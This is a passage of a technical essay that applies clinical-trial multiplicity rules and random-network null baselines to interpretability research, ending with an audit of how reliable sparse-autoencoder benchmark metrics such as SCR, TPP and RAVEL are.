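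In this example Benjamini–Hochberg gives the same four positives as no correction at all, but only because most of the p-values are small. If 0.030 were the only one of the five below 0.05, its threshold would be 0.01 and it would fail. The procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Benjamini and Yekutieli published a stricter version in 2001 that works under any dependence, and on these p-values it leaves only one positive. (The FDA guidance describes a "Hochberg procedure", which is a different method. It controls the family-wise rate, and here it gives two positives, like Holm's.)

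### Naming the endpoints and ordering the tests

These corrections work only if everyone knows how many tests there were. The FDA therefore wants companies to specify all endpoints, time points, patient groups, doses and analyses before they see the data, and not to change the plan once they know which patients got which treatment. Primary endpoints are those that would establish that the drug works. Secondary endpoints may support further claims, and the correction has to cover primary and secondary endpoints together. All other endpoints are exploratory and need no correction because the company can't base conclusions on them.

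European rules are similar but older. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, formerly EMEA) uses its *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002). It released a draft replacement in 2017 (Taylor, *European Regulatory Roundup*, 2017), but its *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) still lists the revision as ongoing.

Under the 2002 text, multiplicity matters whenever investigators can choose the most favourable of several results. Trying two statistical methods and keeping the better one is a multiple comparison, even if the published paper contains a single p-value. Repeating the main analysis on slightly different sets of patients to check that the result holds up does not count as one. The EMEA also thought it "highly unlikely" that regulators would accept a benefit in one subgroup when the trial as a whole had found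 none. An interpretability paper makes the same kind of claim if it finds no overall advantage over a baseline and then reports a win at layer 12.

Investigators can avoid dividing the error rate by ordering the tests in advance. In a fixed-sequence procedure, they test each endpoint at the full 5 per cent level and stop at the first failure. A false claim requires wrongly rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the sequence, which has at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. However, a bad order can cause investigators to lose a real finding. In the FDA's example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The second doesn't count because the first failed, although it would have passed under a Bonferroni correction.

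Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of endpoints. In the serial version, every primary endpoint must succeed before the investigators test any secondary one, and the secondary endpoints then share the full 5 per cent error rate. In the parallel version, one primary success is enough, but the investigators must split the error rate among the primary endpoints, and only the shares of those that succeed pass to the secondary group.

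Closed testing can be used to derive all the family-wise methods described so far, except the Hochberg procedure in its more general uses. With two endpoints, A and B, investigators who want to claim an effect on A must reject two hypotheses at the 5 per cent level: that the drug has no effect on A, and that it has no effect on either endpoint. With more endpoints, they must reject every hypothesis that includes A, alone or with other endpoints. One of the hypotheses names exactly the endpoints the drug doesn't affect, and investigators can't make a false claim without rejecting it, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. Testing each joint hypothesis by Bonferroni gives Holm's procedure, while testing each one only by its highest-ranked endpoint gives the fixed sequence.

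### Moving between non-inferiority and superiority

A company that has shown its drug to be non-inferior may also want to claim superiority if the whole confidence interval lies above zero. With a single endpoint, this needs no correction, because a superior drug is necessarily non-inferior and the two tests form a natural sequence. The EMA's *Switching between superiority and non-inferiority* (2000) allowed it on the grounds that it is "a simple closed test procedure" (quoted in Yee, *From Non-Inferiority to Superiority*). The agency's website already marks that text as superseded by a 2025 draft, which asks companies to plan both claims in advance and include them in a formal testing procedure, even if both rely on the same confidence interval.

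Suppose a company shows that a drug is non-inferior on one endpoint, then tests it for superiority on that endpoint and for non-inferiority on a second. If neither further claim is true, there are two chances of a false positive, so the FDA wants the company either to put the tests in order or to divide the error rate between them.

Claiming non-inferiority after a trial fails to show superiority has problems that no statistical correction can fix. The trial has no non-inferiority margin. The EMA also notes that the comparator may be unsuitable, and that because the trial wasn't run with non-inferiority in mind, departures from the protocol may have made the drugs look alike.

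### Success on any endpoint or on all of them

The FDA gives the example of a burn treatment that might speed up wound closure or reduce scarring, where either benefit would be enough. Because the trial has two ways to succeed, the company must correct for multiple comparisons. A migraine drug has to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light, so the company can test each endpoint at the full 5 per cent. If the drug doesn't affect one of them, the company could wrongly claim that it relieves both only by getting a false positive on that endpoint, which has at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. Schuirmann's two one-sided tests need no correction for the same reason.

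Requiring success on every endpoint lowers a trial's power. If a trial has an 80 per cent chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, its chance of succeeding on both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If the endpoints are negatively correlated, that chance could fall to 60 per cent. Raising it back to 80 per cent would require about a 90 per cent chance on each endpoint, and so more patients. Some people have suggested compensating by testing each endpoint at a significance level of 6 or 7 per cent, but the FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence on each aspect of the disease that the drug has to improve.

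A paper claiming that a random baseline matches an SAE on each of eight metrics is making the same kind of claim as the one for the migraine drug. It has to show equivalence on every metric, each with its own margin, but it can run each test at the full 5 per cent level. Suppose the metrics are independent, each has a margin of 2 points, and the spread between seeds is the same as in the earlier example. Even if the two methods are identical, the team needs about 33 seeds per method for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence on one metric, and about 56 for the same chance on all eight.

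Tests for a difference are the wrong tests for showing that two methods match, and applying a Bonferroni correction to them makes that claim easier to make, because the correction guards against false claims of difference. Many papers test for differences, apply Bonferroni to look rigorous, find nothing significant and conclude that the methods match. Suppose that the SAE is really 3 points better on all eight metrics and the team runs five seeds per method. The chance that no metric shows a significant difference is about 4 per cent without correction and about one half with Bonferroni.

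The correct procedure depends on exactly what the paper claims:

| Claim about eight metrics | What to test | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE beats the baseline on at least one | superiority on each | yes |
| The SAE beats the baseline on all eight | superiority on each | no |
| The baseline matches the SAE on all eight | equivalence on each | no |
| The baseline matches the SAE on the five metrics where the results were closest | equivalence on all eight | yes |
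| The SAE is no worse on any and better on at least one | non-inferiority on each, then superiority on each | only for superiority |

The fourth claim needs a correction for multiple comparisons because the team chose the five metrics after seeing the results. The team can apply Holm's procedure to the equivalence tests, using the larger of the two one-sided p-values for each metric.

Adding a deliberately bad dictionary to check assay sensitivity doesn't require correction either, provided that all three comparisons have to succeed. Researchers then can't claim success by picking whichever comparison came out well. The EMEA gives this rule for drug trials that include placebo as a third arm.

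Averaging the eight metrics into one score would also avoid the problem by leaving only one test. Heart trials do something similar when they count heart attacks, strokes and deaths as a single outcome. But the parts may not matter equally. In RENAAL, a kidney trial that the FDA describes, 52 per cent of first events were a doubling of creatinine in the blood, 19 per cent were kidney failure and 29 per cent were deaths. A drug could improve the total by affecting only creatinine. Averaging is riskier still for claims of equivalence, because a baseline that is much better than the SAE on one metric and much worse on another can match it on average.

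### Which error rate to control

Family-wise control suits a small number of claims that people will act on separately. Doctors prescribe a drug for one condition at a time, so a patient treated on the basis of a false claim is not helped if 95 per cent of the claims on the label are true. For trials with several treatment arms, the EMEA calls family-wise control "a minimal prerequisite for confirmatory claims". A paper that names the two or three metrics on which its method wins should meet the same standard, and with so few tests the loss of power is modest.

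With thousands of tests, the loss of statistical power can be severe. Bonferroni would have required a p-value below about 0.000006 for each voxel in the salmon. Bennett and colleagues consider the correction too conservative for most brain scans, because neighbouring voxels are highly correlated and there are therefore far fewer independent tests than voxels. Other family-wise methods account for the correlation, for example by shuffling the data to see how large the biggest result tends to be by chance.

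FDR control suits a search whose results somebody will check, such as a screen of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents for ones related to deception. If a later experiment can remove the false positives, accepting some is better than missing most of the real ones to avoid a single mistake. The drawback is that the guarantee applies to the list as a whole, not to each item, and adding easy discoveries can make doubtful ones pass. Suppose a study has one p-value of 0.03 and four above 0.1. Benjamini–Hochberg at the 0.05 level declares none of them positive. If the researchers add 20 tests of known effects, each with a p-value of 0.0001, the 0.03 ranks 21st of 25. Its threshold becomes 0.042 and it passes, although nothing about that result has changed. It would still fail under Holm's procedure, where its threshold would be 0.05/5 = 0.01.

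Even FDR control can be too strict when missing an effect would be very harmful. When investigators run many tests to flag possible side effects, the EMEA calls correction "counterproductive" and relies on people who know the drug to judge which warnings are plausible. An auditor looking for signs of dangerous behaviour in a model could reasonably do the same, provided that the flags are used only to start an investigation.

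Researchers can also search one half of their data with a loose threshold and test what they find in the other half. Bennett and colleagues accept this because the second test is independent of the selection. Splitting the data also avoids overestimating effects, a problem that correction doesn't fix. If researchers pick the voxels that respond most strongly and report their average response from the same data, the result will be too high even when every selected effect is real, because they have partly selected for noise that raised the measured response.

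## Randomly initialised networks as the control for probes and autoencoders

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes findings that come from noise, but it doesn't remove real effects that have a source other than training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates both with 300 sentences from film reviews and a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Some directions in this network's activations correlate with whether a sentence is positive or negative at p < 0.05, but the correlations are weak and would probably not survive a correction. A probe trained on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than chance on sentences outside its training set. A correction won't remove that result if the activations carry information about the words. To claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment, a researcher has to show that the trained model does better than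 randomly initialised networks.

### From saliency maps to probes

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) made early and influential use of this control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's answer. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the networks' weights. Such a map can't be showing what the classifier learned. It may look convincing only because it follows the outlines of objects in the picture, which don't depend on the weights.

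At about the same time, researchers found that probes could recover information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings, the vectors that represent words or sentences. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed a different concern, whether the probe had learned the task by memorising words. In later studies, SAEs and methods that look for the components responsible for a behaviour produced plausible explanations of random networks.

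### A p-value from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out examples. They apply the whole method to the trained network and then, from scratch, to each of B randomised networks. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

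The null hypothesis is that the trained network is one more draw from the distribution that produced the random ones. It is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). The added 1s count the trained network itself. Without them, a trained network that ranked above every random one would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

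With B = 20 random networks, a trained network that beats all of them gets p = 1/21, or 0.048, which is just significant at the 5 per cent level. If one random network matches it, p is 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is not significant. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. The result is then still significant if four random networks beat the trained one, because 5/101 is 0.0495.

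Both versions keep the false positive rate at or below 5 per cent, but the one with B = 100 misses fewer real effects. A trained network that scores higher than 98 per cent of all possible random networks has about a two-thirds chance of passing with B = 20 and a 95 per cent chance with B = 100.

Testing several layers separately requires more random networks. The standard BERT has 12 layers, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042. With B = 100, no layer could pass, and researchers would need at least 239 random networks. They can use fewer by comparing the trained network's best score across all layers with each random network's best score. That is a single test, so it needs no correction.

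The p-value is also a poor measure of the size of the advantage. With B = 100, a trained network that narrowly beats every random one gets the same p-value, 0.0099, as one that beats them all by 30 points.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

The paper tries the test on three probing tasks, each with B = 100.

The first used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer of BERT, a linear probe predicted sentiment from the average activation over the sentence. It was scored by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data and predicting the rest, ten times over. The trained network beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but it was not significantly better than the random networks at any layer. At the 5 per cent level, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well or better at each layer.

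The experiment shows that beating chance was very weak evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment, but it doesn't establish that BERT represents sentiment no better than a random network. The experiment had no equivalence margin, and BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, which could be a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

The second task is to predict each word's part of speech, using 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of labelled text. The weak baseline always guessed the most common tag. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. The effects were also much smaller than against the weak baseline. The comparison with random networks measures how much training adds, so the other layers can still contain information about parts of speech. Much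 of that information is available from the identity of the word alone and survives a pass through random layers.

The third task repeats an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark, who looked for a map of the world inside language models. A linear probe predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations that Pythia-160m, a small open model, produces for its name. The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the transformer layers that process them had random weights.

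The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks reduced the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones. Because random networks of the same design give nearly identical scores, this slight gap was about 25 times the spread of their scores by the final layers.

The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in its embeddings. That conclusion requires the final layers to beat the embeddings' 0.45 as well as the random networks' 0.38. Random blocks lose some of the information in the embeddings, so a network that passed its embeddings through unchanged would beat the random networks without computing anything about geography.

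### Choosing what to randomise

The place experiment also shows that the interpretation of a result depends on the choice of null. The embeddings are trained, so any geographic information in them counts as a finding if the null randomises every weight, but as part of the baseline if it randomises only the blocks. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report which null they used.

| What is random | Explanation ruled out by beating it | Explanation still possible |
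|---|---|---|
| All weights | The text and the architecture are enough without training | The embeddings hold the information and later layers add nothing |
| Transformer blocks only | Trained embeddings and random blocks are enough | Trained blocks only preserve the embeddings better |
| One block | The finding does not depend on what that block learned | The block only passes information along |
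| Labels, shuffled across examples | The score is luck or overfitting | A random network would score as well |
| Labels, one random tag per word | The probe can memorise any tags equally well | A random network would score as well |

Shuffling the labels takes the least compute of these controls, because the activations stay the same, but it is also the weakest test. A probe trained on shuffled labels scores at chance on average on held-out data, so comparing against it is only a more careful way to check that the real probe beats chance.

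A null that suits one method may not suit another. Randomly rotating the activations changes what each neuron does but keeps everything else, so it is a good null for the claim that single neurons stand for concepts. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction as easily as the original.

All this takes little compute for probes, because nobody has to retrain the language model and some nulls need at most one extra pass through it. SAEs take more because each random network needs its own SAE. Heap and colleagues report that their experiments on one graphics processor took about an hour per network for the smallest Pythia model and 70 hours for the largest. Twenty random networks would take about 20 hours for the smallest model and 1,400 for the largest.

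### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

The idea of training SAEs on random networks dates from when SAEs became popular. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic tried it with a randomly initialised one-layer model. They found many latents that responded to a single token, and others they could not interpret, which responded to odd mixtures of contexts. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

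Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on five versions of the network:

- the trained network;
- a network with random weights throughout, drawn to have the same mean and variance as each of the trained weight matrices;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the "step-0" network, which is Pythia as its developers initialised it before training;
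- a noise control, in which the trained network receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

The second and third versions keep the overall scale of the trained weights, which may be very different from the scale at initialisation. On several measures of SAE quality, they resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 network did. A researcher who used only the step-0 network as the null might therefore attribute a difference to learning when it came from the scale of the weights.

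Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. They highlighted tokens in passages of text, some where the latent was active and some where it wasn't. A language model then used the description to judge which tokens were correctly highlighted. The score is an AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest model, they list the results for 16 randomly chosen latents from each version, two from each of eight layers. The average score is 0.85 for the trained network, 0.87 for each of the two rescaled random networks, 0.84 for step-0 and 0.49 for the noise control. The highest of the 80 scores, a perfect 1.0, is for a random network's latent that responds to the "&" sign.

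These averages hide a pattern. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is zero for a latent that responds to one token only. Splitting the 16 latents into earlier and later layers gives:

| Network | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
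| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The individual numbers are rough because each cell has only eight latents, but they fit what Heap and colleagues found in the full samples. In the trained network, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, and their descriptions score worse. In the random networks, latents stay tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The score measures how easy a latent is to describe rather than how much the network learned. A description like "responds to the word *vegetables*" is easy to write and check, so a random network can outscore a trained one because its latents are simpler.

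Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks give such tidy latents. The first is that text is already sparse, meaning that only a few of its many possible features are present at any point, and random layers preserve this sparsity. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few features active, so an SAE can still look for them.

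The second explanation is that random layers make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 512 features, about five active at a time, packed into 256 dimensions. These data were much easier for SAEs to represent sparsely than Gaussian noise was. But after both passed through a small random network, the difference nearly vanished, which suggests that the network had created sparsity itself. In a similar test with word vectors, the random network again made both the vectors and the noise easier to represent.

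Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. But the second explanation can only help explain how well SAEs reconstruct activations. A description of a latent predicts where it will be active only if the activations depend on the text. In the noise control, the activations don't depend on which word is present, and the scores fall to chance.

In an early draft, Heap and colleagues took their results to suggest that SAEs offer limited insight into what a network has learned. In the version presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, they conclude more narrowly that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. They recommend random baselines as a routine check, along with measures of how abstract the latents are. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion well. It doesn't support the earlier one, because the entropies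 show that SAEs find something different in trained networks than in random ones.

### How similar is "similar"?

On Pythia-1B, Karvonen and colleagues found significantly higher scores for the trained network than for the random one on every metric except targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the latents most relevant to one category harms only the probe for that category. They point out that the comparison is misleading here because probes on the random network start from a much lower accuracy. They also warn that most of their metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same network.

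The exception may not matter much, because Chanin concludes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody should use this metric to evaluate SAEs. But he says the same of spurious correlation removal, so we should probably exclude the trained network's win on that metric too.

Both "similar" and "significantly higher" can correctly describe the same difference in scores, depending on how many latents are compared. Among the 16 printed latents, scores have a standard deviation of about 0.12 within each version. If that holds generally, a difference of 2 points (0.02 on the AUROC scale) will usually not be significant when 100 latents are compared with 100 others, because the threshold is about 3 points. Karvonen and colleagues score 1,000 latents per SAE, which would lower the threshold to about 1 point if the spread is the same.

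Judging whether a 2-point difference matters requires a margin, which Heap and colleagues did not set. They mainly relied on a comparison with the noise control, in which the scores for trained and random networks were far closer to each other than to the control's. Taken literally, that standard is very loose. The trained network averages 0.85 and the control 0.49, so a random network that scored 0.70 would still be closer to the trained network than to the control, despite scoring 15 points lower than the trained network.

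The 16 printed latents are too few to establish equivalence within a much tighter margin. The trained network scores 1 point lower than the random network with trained embeddings, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. With all 100 latents from a pair of SAEs, the 90 per cent interval would extend about 3 points either side of the estimate, which could establish equivalence within 5 points but not within 2. That result would apply only to that pair of networks, because scoring more latents makes the averages more precise but doesn't show how much another random network would differ. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with several seeds only for the smallest model.

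Choosing a margin is hard because scores depend heavily on how researchers compute them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, found that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in scores. Chance performance also differs between measures. Guessing gives 0.5 on Heap and colleagues' measure. Karvonen and colleagues ask a language model which of 14 passages activate a latent, but ten of the passages are random and mostly don't activate it, so a judge that always answered "none" would be right about 71 per cent of the time. A margin of 5 points therefore means different things on the two measures.

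The evidence is also mixed on the score's assay sensitivity, meaning its ability to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones on text. The noise control shows only that the score can distinguish text from noise. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained deliberately small SAEs, with a dictionary only twice the size of the activation vector and four latents active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the normal SAEs, yet their descriptions scored about as well. SAEs trained on only a million tokens did score much worse in the later layers. Because the score misses at least one serious defect, the same score for two networks is weak evidence that their SAEs are equally good.

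### Objections to the comparison

Some researchers object to comparing a random network to the dead salmon, because the salmon was not processing the photographs, whereas a random network contains a scrambled but largely intact copy of its input. A latent that responds to "vegetables" does detect the word, and a probe trained on a random BERT can correctly identify nouns. On this view, a finding can be true even if a random network gives the same result.

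Whether a random network counts as a null baseline depends on the claim. It is a null baseline for the claim that a network learned to work out parts of speech, because a random network has learned nothing. It isn't one for the claim that parts of speech are readable from the activations, because they can be readable from a random network's activations too. Interpretability papers often show only that something is readable but claim that it was learned when they say that a model "represents" it. An auditor who only wants a detector for some kind of text doesn't need to know whether training produced the signal, and should instead compare the detector with others that take little compute.

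A second objection is that formal tests would stifle exploration. Much interpretability work involves searching latents for something interesting, and researchers can't specify a score and a null before they know what they are looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. (It also exempts studies of whether people find explanations usable.) As with exploratory endpoints in drug trials, the exemption should not extend to conclusions. A researcher can report an intriguing latent without a p-value, but a claim in the paper's abstract that the model has a feature for deception needs a test on new data.

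The most important practical objection is that a comparison between networks can't establish what one particular latent reflects. An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, and an auditor may care about three. Even if the average score is the same for trained and random networks, those three could reflect something that only training produces. Heap and colleagues found direct evidence that such latents exist. In the random networks, latents that responded to many different tokens generally had poor descriptions, but the trained network had some with good descriptions. One published example, from layer 20, responds to parts of surnames such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and its description scores 0.90.

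Even if the trained network beats the random ones on average, any given latent may still be of a kind that a random network would produce. Testing a single latent therefore requires a null for single latents. If a researcher has searched a trained network's whole dictionary for the latent that best detects deception, the fair comparison is with the best latent from an equally thorough search of each random network's dictionary. Comparing it with a typical latent from a random network would make an advantage that comes from the search look like an effect of training.

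## Whether benchmark scores can tell a good autoencoder from a bad one

Assay sensitivity is also in doubt for scores other than those for latents' descriptions. In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit that checks six of its metrics for insensitivity and related faults.

### Six ways to score an autoencoder

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How accurately a probe can classify texts, for example by language or profession, if it sees only the k most relevant latents |
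| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 and more careful fitting of the probe |
| Automated interpretation | How well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written description of it |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some latents can make the model believe that Paris is in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How much of a probe's bias disappears when researchers delete the N latents most related to the bias |
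| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the N latents most relevant to one category harms only that category's probe |

SCR needs an example. A probe that has seen only male professors and female nurses learns to rely on gender. Researchers set the N latents most associated with gender to zero and test the probe on a balanced set of people. The score is

SCR = (A_after − A_biased) / (A_unbiased − A_biased)

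where each A is an accuracy, and A_unbiased belongs to a probe trained to predict profession directly.

SAEBench also measures reconstruction, absorption and unlearning. Absorption happens when a latent for, say, words starting with S fails to activate on a few such words because more specific latents activate instead. The unlearning metric tests whether suppressing latents can remove dangerous biological knowledge and leave other knowledge intact. Chanin did not audit absorption, because it is a single fault, or unlearning, because it requires chat models.

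### One autoencoder, five scores

Chanin scored a single SAE five times on each metric, changing only the random choices in the evaluation, so any spread in the scores is noise in the metric. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models.

Suppose the five scores have a standard deviation of s. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of s√2. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the multiplier from the t distribution is 2.776, so

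smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

If s were known exactly, the factor would be only 2.77, but five runs give a rough estimate of it.

| Metric | Average score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
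| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With one run per SAE, TPP could distinguish another SAE from this one only if the other scored almost twice as high or close to zero. RAVEL's combined score is steady even though the two scores it averages are noisy, apparently because their errors nearly cancel.

Noise this large also limits claims that two SAEs perform equally well. If two SAEs get identical scores in one run each, the 90 per cent interval for the difference still extends about 3.0 times s either side of zero. That is 0.027 for one-latent sparse probing and 0.063 for TPP, or two thirds of the TPP score.

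Averaging several runs narrows the interval, though by less than Chanin suggests. He puts the smallest reliable difference at about 1.6s with three runs per SAE and 1.0s with five, but his formula gives 2.3s and 1.5s. He also writes that s varies up to about twofold between SAEs, but in his tables the s for TPP with 50 latents ranges from 0.003 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.025 on a smaller one for Gemma. Researchers should therefore measure s on their own SAEs.

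Karvonen and colleagues wanted all the metrics to be deterministic. Fixing the seed makes a score repeatable, but the score could still vary with other seeds. Averages over many latents also hide how unstable the score of one latent can be. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a latent that a language model explained five times, from five samples of text, each time as something like formal or technical writing. A score based on predicting how strongly the latent activates ranged from −0.316 to 0.707, while a detection score, which is closer to SAEBench's method, stayed between 0.50 and 0.65.

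### Scores that fall during training

Repeatable scores can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at intervals during training. Two had a standard design, and two were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries so that general concepts come first. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's combined score improved with training. SCR and TPP scores fell during training for all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more latents. At SCR's usual setting of 10 latents, the score fell for the two standard SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

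Chanin argues that the decline implies an absurd conclusion, that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. His argument is overstated because his slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens. It is also possible that later training improves reconstruction while mixing concepts together, in which case a falling score would be correct. Data with known features can help settle this.

Researchers more often compare close variants than very different designs, so Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs, with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step sampled. For each of 34 scores (many are one metric at different settings), he calculated how much of the variation came from the variant and how much from the seed or checkpoint. The variant accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation in only seven scores, a level that pure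 noise would exceed less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven were basic statistics (three measures of reconstruction and the share of latents that are ever active). The other three were two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's combined score.

Which metrics make the list depends on how the test treats checkpoints from the same training run. Chanin's simulation of pure noise treats them as independent, which they are not. On his published figures, an analysis of variance that counts each run once would drop RAVEL from the list and add others, including two versions of TPP. A more basic problem is that nobody knows whether these four variants differ in quality beyond their differences in reconstruction. If they don't, a metric that fails to separate them is working properly.

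### A test with known features

Testing whether benchmark scores identify the better SAE requires knowing which SAE is better. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations for this purpose. It has 16,384 random feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, a program chooses which features are active (about 34 on average), gives each a strength, and adds up their directions, weighted by strength. Some features tend to occur together. Others form trees, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can be active only when its more general parent, such as "animal", is also active.

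An SAE is trained only on the sums, but researchers can compare its dictionary with the true one. They pair each latent with a different true feature so that the pairs match as well as possible overall, then average the cosine similarity of the paired directions. A second score, F1, measures how close a latent comes to being active exactly when its feature is. The best SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained had an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The data therefore leave room for some SAEs to be better than others.

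For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, with 4,096 latents each, and built synthetic versions of three metrics. He then checked whether each metric ranked the SAEs as the true scores did. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.)

| Metric | Correlation with similarity to true features | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combinations of features | +0.87 | +0.51 |
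| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Chanin uses a lenient rule that counts a metric as valid if it tracks either true score. TPP still fails at its usual setting of 10 latents, and SCR at 500 latents tends to give worse SAEs higher scores.

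He also built an oracle, a perfect SAE whose dictionary consists of 4,096 true features and whose latents are active exactly when they should be. At SCR's usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so deleting ten also removes useful ones. That would also explain why the metric gets worse as N grows, and perhaps why it falls during training.

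Sparse probing has a different weakness, which is that SAEs of different quality can get nearly the same score. With 16 latents and single features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. With a margin of 0.01, almost any two of these SAEs would count as equivalent.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The case against SCR and TPP is fairly strong, because both failed on real activations as well as synthetic ones. But the training tests used few SAEs, all on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the four longest-trained SAEs had only one seed each. The synthetic test could not cover RAVEL or automated interpretation, which need real language.

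Tests on synthetic data also assume that features are directions that add up, which may be false of some concepts in a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails under such ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is weaker for a metric, which could fail on artificial tasks and still work on text. Results on synthetic data can also depend on how researchers train the SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best. Korznikov and colleagues used the same synthetic data with their own training settings and a slightly different measure, and Matryoshka SAEs came last of four designs.

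One of the audit's arguments against SCR is weak. When Chanin changed how often features occur or how much their strength varies, SCR's correlation with the true similarity went from +0.90 in one version to −0.10 in another. But each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation across five items has a standard deviation of 0.5 when there is no relationship.

### Positive controls

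Researchers can check a metric's assay sensitivity with a positive control, a comparison that they know should show a difference. Chanin ran two such controls on a real Gemma SAE. In one, he replaced the SAE's weights with random ones but kept the number of active latents the same. In the other, he shuffled the dictionary so that each latent was active in the same places but had the wrong direction.

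| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled dictionary | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The shuffling does not change the top three metrics, because they use only where latents are active. Two SAEs could therefore match on these metrics and still have entirely different directions. Chanin says that all six metrics detect the random SAE, but the evidence for TPP is weak. He ran each version three times, and if the spreads he reports (0.029 and 0.004) are standard deviations, the difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

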